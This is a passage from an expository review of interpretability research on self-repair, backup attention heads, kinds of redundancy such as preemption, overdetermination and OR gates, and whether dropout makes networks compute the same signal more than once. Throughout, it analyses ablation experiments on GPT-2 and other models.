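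Ablating the backups along with the name movers also shows that the backups step in. It reduced the logit difference by 1.30, compared with 0.28 for ablating the name movers alone. The backups therefore contributed about 1.0 once the name movers were gone, compared with 0.30 when Gong and colleagues ablated them in the otherwise intact model. If the backups had been opposing components that were now inactive, ablating them would have had no further effect.

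Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while freezing the backups at their intact outputs, and the freezing lowered the logit difference by 0.57. This number matches the backups' intact contribution only by coincidence. Freezing opposing heads would also have lowered the logit difference, so the result confirms that the response matters but doesn't show whether the backups stepped in or stopped opposing. The drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups gained. Part of that gain probably comes from rescaling, which freezing the heads doesn't prevent, and later components may also have responded to the freezing.

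The backups' response was gradual too. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This growth is almost linear, as Ahmad and colleagues' law predicts. The two studies conflict only if we read "counterweight" as "opponent", or "backup" as a part that stays completely inactive until it switches on, and neither description fits these heads.

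Backup head 10.6 seems to give different results in the two studies. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, its direct contribution tripled, from +0.07 to +0.21. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, its slope was too close to zero to count as reliable. But Gong and colleagues deleted three heads and measured the direct contribution of 10.6, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped the values of two heads and measured the total effect of changing 10.6. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference for the swap, all ten heads had reliable slopes. A small response near the limit of detection is a more likely explanation than a real disagreement.

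Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be backups in the causal sense because they are in the same layer as the two earliest name movers. Ahmad and colleagues leave them out because intervening on a head can't affect other heads in its layer. Both heads compute the same outputs whether or not the name movers are present, so any growth in their contributions comes from the final rescaling. The real response came from the six backups in layers 10 and 11.

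Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads are normally suppressed because many layers work on the same prediction in turn, each reducing the remaining error. An early head that moves a name would also leave a signal in the residual stream that this has been done, and a later head with the same ability would then do less. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names. This shows that the backups respond to the same input, but not that the name movers' output is what normally suppresses them, since the swap also removes everything else computed in between. Gong and colleagues' gradual removal is better evidence on that point because it changed only the name movers.

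Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into that head's input, the head contributed less. We would expect this if the output included a "done" signal, though they regard the idea as speculative and list evidence against it.

### Which of these are cases of preemption?

A component that responds to an ablation is a preempted backup if it contributes little to the effect in the intact run because the primary component is active, and contributes substantially once the primary is removed. Most known mechanisms of self-repair don't meet this definition.

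| What responds | Intact run | After the ablation | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small | Weak support, as a group | Stronger support | Preemption, though incomplete |
| Heads 9.0 and 9.7 | Support | The same output, rescaled | Joint contribution |
| Head 10.7, erasing MLP layers, anti-erasure neurons | Opposition | Less opposition | Released opposition |
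| Attention layer 20 in Chinchilla | Depends on its heads | Larger contribution | Undecided |
| Final normalisation | Scales every contribution | Scales them up | No replacement |
| Softmax, two equally weighted tokens with the same value | Half the output each | All of it from one | Overdetermination |

The six GPT-2 heads come closest, but unlike the backup in a textbook case, they are already active before anything is removed, and the classification again depends on which effect we choose. The name movers are ordinary causes of the exact logit difference, since removing them changes it. Suppose instead that the effect is a logit difference of at least 2. Removing either the name movers or all eight backups leaves the average above 2 (2.29 and about 2.3), but removing both lowers it to about 1.3, so the two groups are redundant. The average also falls below 2, to about 1.7, if the name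 movers are removed and the backups are held at their level in the intact model, so what the backups were already contributing wasn't enough. The average stays above 2 without the name movers only because the backups then contribute more, which makes this preemption and not overdetermination.

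## Do networks contain causes that are each sufficient, or only parts that add up?

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a case of preemption. It is harder to tell whether trained networks also contain overdetermination, in which both causes are at work in the intact run. This is partly because researchers use the word "redundancy" for at least four different things, only one of which is overdetermination.

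### Four meanings of redundancy

The first meaning of redundancy is correlated activity. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output while language models wrote 100-token answers. For each pair of heads, they separated the information that either head's activity carries by itself (redundancy) from the information that only the two together carry (synergy). Pairs in the early and late layers were mostly redundant, and pairs in the middle layers were mostly synergistic. But this measure ignores the direction of the outputs, and two heads' outputs can grow and shrink together while adding quite different vectors to the residual stream.

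Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that adding noise to the redundant group of heads lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark less than adding noise to random heads or to the synergistic group. They regard this as the robustness that redundancy should provide. However, if those heads had only each other as backups, disturbing them all at once should have lowered accuracy a lot. The small effect suggests that they matter less to the task, or that heads outside the group can do their work.

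A second meaning is that the same information can be read in several places. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked 20% of the neurons at random from the last hidden layer of an image-recognition network. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to sort images into ten classes using only those neurons. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a probe trained on the whole layer, and other random picks did about as well. But each subset had its own newly trained probe, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network's own later weights, which were fitted to the full layer, would work with a fifth of it.

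A new probe can perform far better than a network's own final classifier when both are applied after the same layer. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. They scored classifiers by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After the fourth layer, a new probe scored 0.977, but the network's own final classifier scored 0.111. The information was there, but the network had to re-express it in a later layer before its classifier could use it.

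People also call a part redundant if pruning it does little harm. Mueller cites pruning as evidence that redundancy is common, but a part may be dispensable because it does nothing useful. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that put this attention on the marker at the start of the text. Such a head can be removed without another part having to replace it.

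In the fourth meaning, several components are each sufficient for the output, given the network's actual weights. If they all operate in the intact run, the output is overdetermined.

### Why removal might miss them

Mueller argues that removing components one at a time systematically misses causes that are each sufficient. A layer has many neurons acting at once, and some of them probably push a later component in the same direction, though their roles may differ. In his example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and a third uses both to predict names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the first two may have almost the same effect on the third, so removing either one changes little.

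He also expects the missing causes to be a biased sample. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, removing components one at a time will disproportionately miss those kinds. Preemption is easier to investigate, because researchers can remove a known primary and see which components respond. With overdetermination, no member of the group shows an effect when removed alone, so researchers have no obvious place to start.

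Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, he says, their effects usually add. Each then makes a measurable difference, so researchers can find them all by removing one at a time. How many causes this method misses therefore depends on how often one component makes another unnecessary rather than adding to its effect.

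### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the ways in which "sender" components can combine at a "receiver". In an AND gate the receiver needs every sender, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate their contributions add. They built each gate from two attention heads, A1 and A2, whose summed output x passes through a function:

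AND: Y = ReLU(x − 1)

OR: Y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ADDER: Y = ReLU(x)

Both heads output 1 in the AND and OR gates. In the ADDER gate, A1 outputs 1 and A2 outputs 1.5.

| Gate | Both heads | A2 only | A1 only | Neither | Sum of the two single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Noising removes one of the two heads. This changes the AND gate's output but not the OR gate's, so noising finds both heads of the AND gate and neither head of the OR gate. Denoising restores one head when both are missing. This switches the OR gate on but leaves the AND gate at 0, so denoising finds both heads of the OR gate and neither head of the AND gate. Each method finds both heads of the ADDER gate on its own.

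Chen and colleagues labelled a connection in GPT-2 small AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it by both. On the Mary-and-John task, the senders in an OR gate nearly always had the same role, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. The senders in an AND gate usually had different roles, as when an induction head needs input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output, as we would expect, since each logit is a sum of contributions.

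How common each arrangement appears to be depends on the search method. A greedy search, which tests connections in turn and drops those with little effect, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A method that estimates effects from gradients found far fewer OR connections. A third method, which learns which connections to keep, found few AND or OR connections and many more ADDER ones. Chen and colleagues explain that this third method scores connections individually, which disadvantages gates whose effect is shared among several connections. These proportions therefore don't show how much of GPT-2 consists of OR gates. With all three methods, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

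The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the denoising search keeps too many, it includes weak ADDER connections that the noising search left out, and these are mislabelled as OR. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the same number of connections from each search.

An OR label doesn't rule out preemption, either. In the preemption network where A2 feeds the backup, Y = A1 + ReLU(A2 − A1). When both components are at 1, noising either one leaves Y at 1, and when both start at 0, denoising either one raises Y to 1. An OR gate gives the same results, although in this network's intact run only A1's signal gets through.

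### Several circuits for one task

If a network has several sufficient routes to an answer, different searches may find different circuits. When an OR gate joins two routes, a circuit that contains only one is still perfectly faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because it excludes the complete circuit and leaves a tie between the two incomplete ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that small differences between inputs can determine which route a greedy search keeps.

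Something similar happens in real models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that both perform the Mary-and-John task with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. Rai and Ganguly kept six of the particle classifier's 16 attention heads and switched off the rest. The six they chose scored an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well as the chosen set, though some scored below 0.65.

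These results show that more than one set of components can be enough, but not that more than one set produces the output in the intact run, because ablating everything outside a circuit can activate backups within it. The random sets of six may also share an important head. One head alone reached 88.6% of the full network's AUC, so the successful sets may not be real alternatives.

### The same word for opposite results

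Some papers call a joint effect "redundant" when it is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Applied to removals, this definition would count the AND gate as redundant, not the OR gate, because the joint loss in the table is smaller than the sum of the separate losses for the AND gate and larger for the OR gate.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed related features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The features were directions in the model's activations, found by an auxiliary network. Removing two together had, on average, 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. Kendiukhov concludes that each feature is sufficient to represent its biological pathway's contribution. But if each were sufficient, removing one should do almost nothing,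 and removing them all should do much more than the sum. The results fit better with overlapping effects, where removing one feature already does much of the damage that removing the next would have done.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses the same labels for attention heads, calling them "redundant" if their joint effect is less than the sum of their individual effects and "synergistic" if it is greater. *ApproxBrain* (2026) likewise calls neurons synergistic if the network can lose any one of them but not all of them, which Mueller calls redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use "synergistic" in a different sense from any of these papers.

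The interpretation of a small joint effect also depends on the direction of the experiment. In denoising, restoring either head of the OR gate raises the output by 1, and restoring both also raises it by 1. The joint effect is half the sum of the two individual effects, so here a small joint effect does point to an OR gate.

### Damage that exceeds the sum

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared single and joint removals in small transformers with 20 components each (16 attention heads and four MLP layers). Ye trained ten of them to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. In each network, Ye picked out components that ranked much higher by a gradient-based score than by removal effect. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

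This joint loss is 14 times the average loss from removing one component. Ye describes it as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but adding the individual losses would also give a total several times the average. Another of Ye's tests allows a fairer comparison because it removed only two of these components from each network. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average, about four times the 6.2 points expected from adding two average losses. The excess is still large, though these two components may not have been average ones.

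The ten networks also differed greatly. In one, removing single components slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss only 14, less than the sum of two single losses. Ye chose components whose removal did little compared with their gradient score, which partly accounts for the small single losses but not for the joint losses. Most of these networks therefore seem to contain groups of components that matter much more together than individually.

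A large effect from removing many parts together is weaker evidence that each part is sufficient when a study doesn't also remove those same parts one at a time. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablated a community of heads in GPT-2 small and destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. That community contained all five known induction heads, and the loss could be the sum of their contributions and those of the other members. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a single unit hardly changed the network's predictions, while removing the direction that many units share did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. This shows that the shared direction matters, but many small contributions that add up could produce the same result.

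Ye's accuracy measure may account for some of the excess, because it counts a list as correct only if every number is in the right place. If each removal lowers the correct number's logit by the same amount, the first few removals may change no answers and the next may change many. Accuracy then falls by more than the sum of the losses from single removals, even though the effects on the logit add up.

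### An overdetermined answer with additive logits

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measured both kinds of effect in models that take images as well as text. They showed each model recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They kept only the images for which the model correctly answered "red" and also answered "blue" when asked about the strawberry in the picture. By swapping activations between the two questions, they found a small group of heads that helped the model answer from memory. They set those heads' outputs to zero, first one at a time and then all together.

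| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 of 784 | 8 of 208 |
| Images tested | 212 | 121 |
| Answers changed by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers changed by removing the most influential single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's changes that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL, removing the group of heads changed about 145 answers, and for about 124 of these no single head was necessary. PaliGemma depended much more on one head. General damage probably doesn't explain these changes, because removing the same groups changed only 2.4% of Qwen-VL's answers about the picture itself and 0.8% of PaliGemma's.

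Even when removing one head didn't change the answer, it lowered the remembered colour's lead over the visible one by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. A researcher who recorded only the answers would have concluded that most of these heads did nothing.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the rest of the network leaves "red" 4 logits behind "blue", and 20 heads each add 0.3 to the lead of "red". With all the heads intact, "red" leads by 20 × 0.3 − 4 = 2 logits. Removing any one head lowers the lead to 1.7 without changing the answer. The answer changes only once seven heads are removed, which leaves a lead of 13 × 0.3 − 4 = −0.1.

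The answer "red" in this example can be called overdetermined, even though no head could produce it alone. If we split those seven heads into a group of three and a group of four, removing the three leaves "red" ahead by 1.1, removing the four leaves it ahead by 0.8, and removing all seven makes it lose. Given the other 13 heads, each group is enough without the other and the answer needs at least one of them, which is Lewis's definition of redundant causes. His causes always rely on such a background, since even a bullet is enough to kill the prisoner only if he isn't wearing armour.

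The same reasoning applies whenever removing a group of heads changes the answer but removing any one of them doesn't. The smallest subset of the group whose removal changes the answer must then contain at least two heads. If we split that subset into any two parts, removing either part alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does. Each of the 124 Qwen-VL answers therefore has at least one pair of redundant causes.

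Removing single heads lowers the lead, so the heads appear to work at the same time in the intact run, which points to overdetermination rather than preemption. This isn't certain for every image, because a head that usually contributes may do nothing on a particular one, and Lietzow and colleagues didn't hold the other heads fixed to check for self-repair. Still, if we count the answer, and not its logit, as the effect, this is good evidence of the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller said nobody had shown.

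### How the margin decides

Mueller contrasts additive causes with redundant ones, but the same causes can be both. Take again the two components that each add 6 to the logit of "Rome". How the answer depends on them is decided by the highest rival logit:

| Highest rival logit | Both components (12) | One component (6) | Neither (0) | The answer "Rome" behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Rome" | "Rome" | Rival | An OR gate |
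| 10 | "Rome" | Rival | Rival | An AND gate |

The two components are the same in each row. A model that assigns high probability to its answer can lose a component and still give that answer, but when the probability is lower, the answer may depend on every component.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined this dependence in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and reaching it requires first identifying the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

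Replacing all 12 neurons changed the answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, replacing either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change it. Since replacing either subset removed "Scar", that answer needed the original values of both, as in an AND gate, and was not overdetermined. "Simba" is overdetermined in a run where both subsets have their new values, because restoring either one alone would leave "Simba" in place.

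These separate subsets were much more common when the model's original answer had a small lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast needs a fresh test. We would expect a difference in this direction if the neurons' contributions roughly added, and they did. A scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons departed clearly from addition.

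The logit itself can be overdetermined only if something between the components and the output saturates, because a plain sum changes whenever one of its terms changes. The softmax inside an attention head can saturate, as in Edin and colleagues' example with two equally weighted tokens. Some of the OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small may also be overdetermination, if they aren't preemption. Removing components one at a time can miss such causes even when researchers measure the logits, and it will miss many more if they record only whether the answer changed.

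## Does dropout make networks compute the same signal more than once?

Nobody designs backups or overlapping parts into a trained network, so something in training must produce them. Dropout is an obvious candidate because it switches off randomly chosen components at each training step. A network trained to give good answers with parts missing might learn to carry important signals in several places.

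### The method and its rationale

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. For each training example, they switched off each hidden neuron with probability 0.5 and trained the rest. After training, they switched all the neurons back on and halved their outgoing weights, so that later layers received the same total input on average as during training. Current software usually scales up the outputs of the remaining neurons during training instead.

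Some neurons are useful only alongside several specific others, and such combinations often work on the training examples but fail on new ones. Hinton and colleagues call this co-adaptation. Dropout discourages it because any of the other neurons may be missing. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compare the idea to conspiracies, where ten groups of five people are probably a better way to create havoc than one group of fifty. If each person turns up nine times out of ten, the group of fifty is complete only 0.5% of the time. The groups of five are redundant causes of the havoc, and at least one of them is complete 99.99% of the time.

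Srivastava and colleagues, who invented dropout, didn't expect it to produce plain copies. They call making many copies of each hidden neuron "a poor solution", for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. Suppose a layer has to protect two numbers, a and b, against the loss of any one neuron. Copying both takes four neurons, but storing a, b and a + b takes only three. If the neuron for a is missing, later neurons can recover a by subtracting b from the sum, but only if they can detect which neuron is missing.

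Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as noise of this kind. If a layer could carry an amount of information C without dropout, and dropout erases a fraction D of its neurons, the layer can reliably carry about C(1 − D). A dropout rate of 0.1 therefore reduces the capacity by about a tenth, if the network has learned an efficient error-correcting code.

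### Why sharing a signal reduces the noise

Even without such codes, dropout favours sharing. Suppose k neurons all hold the same value x, and the next layer adds them up using weights w₁ to wₖ, which sum to w. Without dropout, the total is wx however the weights are divided. With dropout, each neuron stays on with probability q, and its value is then scaled up to x/q. Neuron i therefore contributes wᵢx/q with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its average contribution is wᵢx, as before, with a variance of wᵢ²x²(1 − q)/q. The neurons drop out independently, so their variances add:

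Variance = x² × ((1 − q)/q) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

If the network trains on squared error and this total is its output, the average loss with dropout is the intact network's loss plus this variance. Training therefore favours a small sum of squared weights. For a fixed total w, that sum is smallest when every weight is w/k, which makes the variance 1/k of what it would be with a single neuron.

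Take x = 1, w = 1 and q = 0.5:

| Neurons | Possible totals, with probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, weight 1 | 0 (1/2), 2 (1/2) | 1 |
| k = 4, weights ¼ each | 0 (1/16), 0.5 (4/16), 1 (6/16), 1.5 (4/16), 2 (1/16) | 0.25 |

Four neurons with unequal weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would give a variance of 0.52. At q = 0.9, which is closer to the settings used for language models, the variance is 0.11 for one neuron and 0.03 for four equal ones. Dropout still favors spreading the signal across neurons, but the pressure is a ninth as strong as at q = 0.5.

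Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which can also favour sharing. Applied only to the outgoing weights, this penalty is also proportional to w₁² + … + wₖ², so it is smallest when they are equal. But weight decay usually covers the incoming weights too, and each copy needs its own incoming weights. For example, one ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same thing as four neurons with incoming and outgoing weights of ½, and the squares add up to 2 in both cases. Weight decay on both layers therefore favours neither arrangement, while dropout still favours the four neurons, because each contributes only a quarter of the total.

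### What kind of redundancy to expect

The variance formula predicts parts whose contributions add up, like those of the heads in an ADDER gate, so removing the parts one at a time would reveal them all.

The answer can still be overdetermined. Suppose the rest of the network leaves the right token 4 logits behind its rival, and one component adds 6, for a lead of 2. Removing that component changes the answer. If four components add 1.5 each instead, the lead is the same, but no single component is necessary, because removing any one still leaves the right token 0.5 ahead. Only removing two or more changes the answer.

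The signal can be overdetermined only if the response to it saturates. If the next component caps its input at 1, the best protection against dropout is for each neuron to supply the full amount. With k copies, each kept with probability q, the signal then disappears only when every copy is off at once, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.9, this happens in 1% of training steps with two copies, compared with 10% with a single neuron. In a plain sum, two full copies would instead double the output.

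A silent backup also has to come after the primary, detect that the primary's signal is missing, and compute what that signal would have been. Dropout creates training examples where such a component would help, but the variance formula alone gives no reason to expect one.

### From one signal to a whole network

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out what dropout does to a linear network with one hidden layer. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

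Penalty = ((1 − q)/q) × sum over neurons of (length of incoming weights)² × (length of outgoing weights)²

This has the same form as the variance above. Mianjy and colleagues prove that at the best solution the product of the two lengths is the same for every neuron, so no neuron has much more influence than the others.

Neurons can have equal influence without being copies of each other. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons has to triple one signal, s, and pass on another, t, unchanged. Each neuron uses the same weights for reading and writing. With one neuron per signal, the squared lengths of their weight vectors are 3 and 1, and the penalty is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10. The network computes the same outputs if one neuron reads √3s + t and the other reads √3s − t, both divided by √2. Both squared lengths are then 2, and the penalty falls to 2² + 2² = 8. The two neurons still compute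 different signals, and removing either one damages both outputs.

Mianjy and colleagues also show that, in their version with shared reading and writing weights, the best solution weakens every signal by the same amount and discards any signal that was initially weaker than that amount. Dropout can therefore leave a network computing fewer signals, with each spread more widely.

Nonlinear networks do seem to make copies. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derive the same kind of penalty for these networks when dropout acts on the last hidden layer. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, starting from weights that ordinary training barely changes. With dropout, the neurons' input weights gathered around a few shared directions, which Zhang and Xu call condensation. They also trained a network without dropout until it fitted the data, then switched dropout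 on. The network moved to a condensed solution, as it did when they instead added the penalty to the loss without switching off any neurons. Training on just two examples at a time, which is also noisy, produced no clear condensation, so the penalty seems to cause condensation, rather than noise in general.

Their explanation starts from two neurons whose outputs, o₁ and o₂, must add up to a target on every training example. The penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of o₁ and o₂. If part of o₁ doesn't point along the target, o₂ needs an opposite part to cancel it, and both parts increase the penalty. The penalty is therefore smallest when both outputs point along the target, which makes the neurons real copies that respond to the same thing, although their outputs still add.

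*RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) uses this additivity to compress image classifiers. It replaces two neurons that have identical incoming weights with one neuron whose outgoing weights are the sums of the originals. This doesn't change what the network computes. *RED* first rounds the weights to make exact matches likely, so its results don't show that trained networks contain perfect copies.

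Dropout doesn't always cause condensation. Zhang and Xu saw none when the training set had a single example, and their proof covers only a two-layer ReLU network with a one-dimensional input. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) lists dropout as only one of three partial explanations for condensation. Another is that all the neurons in a layer follow the same equation during training. If this equation has fewer stable points than the layer has neurons, many neurons will end up at the same point, with or without dropout.

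### Experiments that varied the dropout rate

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether dropout protects a network against ablation. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with the correct labels and some with random labels that the network could only memorise. They then set a growing fraction of randomly chosen neurons to zero. Accuracy on the training images hardly fell until that fraction reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels soon began to fail. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that training encourages only as many copies of a signal as the network needs to survive dropout.

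Neurons that each supply part of a signal, without duplicating it, would also explain the result. If 100 neurons each supply 1% of a signal, removing ten weakens it by 10%, which may change few answers. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three rates, so the experiment shows no benefit from additional dropout for them.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, used much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Some networks learned to copy the first of two input bits, and others learned XOR, which means reporting whether the two bits differ. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.5, hidden neurons carried more overlapping information about the next layer. With dropout, the copying networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were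 removed. The XOR networks were still fragile when Proca and colleagues removed the neurons whose information was most useful in combination with others'. Dropout can therefore increase redundancy without protecting every part of a computation.

In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) trained English-to-German translation models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They then ablated each model's 30 attention and MLP blocks one at a time. Models trained with higher dropout generally had more blocks whose removal did little harm. Wang and Tu suggest that dropout leads several blocks to do the same job.

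A second test partly supports them. In models trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, they could remove three or four unimportant blocks together without harm, but removing more made the translations much worse. However, they didn't compare the damage from removing several blocks together across dropout rates. The unimportant blocks' outputs were also less similar to the model's final output than the important blocks' outputs were, scoring 0.42 against 0.54 in the English-to-German model. This may mean some of the unimportant blocks did little. The comparison of dropout rates also seems to use only one random seed.

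Two studies of image classifiers found less evidence that dropout increases redundancy. Nanda and colleagues, who trained new probes on random subsets of neurons, also trained ResNet50 networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8. The results hardly depended on the rate, although the researchers had expected higher rates to spread information more widely. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares neurons by the images that activate them most. It found that 40% dropout made neurons in VGG networks more redundant but changed redundancy little in ResNets.

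Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, seem at first to have found the opposite of redundancy. They trained small networks on several yes-or-no problems at once, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, and estimated how many features each network represented. To do this, they used an auxiliary network to split the activations into features and worked out each feature's share, p, of the total activity. The effective number of features is:

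F = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Four equally active features give F = 4, but if one has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dropout lowered F by up to 50%, with larger drops in narrow networks than in wide ones.

Bereska and colleagues propose that each feature takes up more neurons under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. This matches Mianjy's result that dropout discards weak signals. But accuracy fell along with F, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they learned less of the task. Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary.

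### Why the measures disagree

These studies measured different things under the name of redundancy. Suppose that four neurons all hold the value x = 1. The three networks below differ only in how the next layer uses them:

| Measure | One weight of 1, three of 0 | Four weights of ¼ | Four weights of 1, total capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a new probe read x from any one neuron? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
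| Distinct features in the layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after removing the first neuron | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Output after removing the first three | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean squared error with dropout, q = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

A new probe gives the same result for all three networks, even though dropout strongly favours the third over the first. The probe replaces the outgoing weights, which are the weights dropout should spread out according to the variance formula. The ResNet50 result therefore doesn't show whether dropout made the network's own classifier use more neurons.

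Layer width matters too. ResNet50's last hidden layer, with 2,048 neurons, was already highly redundant. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with narrower versions of this layer, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and with only eight neurons a probe needed about 90% of them. Proca and colleagues' networks had ten neurons per layer, so dropout could add more redundancy.

A count of distinct features falls when neurons that carried different signals begin to carry the same one. If four neurons with four different signals all come to carry one signal, the count falls from 4 to 1. A lower feature count and greater redundancy can therefore be two measures of the same change.

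### Did dropout produce the backups in language models?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. The suspicion is reasonable because dropout in such models usually switches off individual attention weights as well as numbers in the layers' outputs. A name mover head puts most of its attention on one word, so losing that one weight removes most of its signal. If this happens independently to each of the three name movers in 10% of training steps, at least one fails in 27% of steps, and all three fail together in only one step in a thousand. Later heads would therefore often have lowered the loss by supplying the missing name.

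McGrath and colleagues say that self-repair in Chinchilla disproves the hypothesis, since the model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a method that skips randomly chosen layers. This shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but GPT-2 might still have had fewer or weaker backups without it. Much of Chinchilla's response also came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less, so the two models may not have shown the same behaviour.

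Gupta and colleagues ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and found 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from components other than the heads that suppress copied names. But GPT-2 differs from Pythia and Chinchilla in training data and architecture as well as dropout, so we can't attribute any difference in their backups to dropout alone.

Liu and colleagues made the comparison these studies lack, although for another purpose. They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia from scratch, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.3. The models without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Models that used dropout for only the first 35% of training also did worse than those that used none.

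Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in BERT, using two editing methods. MEND, which turns gradients into changes to the model's weights, worked more often on the models trained without dropout. ReFT, which changes the model's internal representations, worked equally well with and without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some of them. They didn't look for the copies or ablate them. Dropout also made the models worse overall, so MEND's lower success rate could have another cause, such as gradients that are less useful for editing. MEND's result is some evidence for copying, but it isn't evidence about backups.

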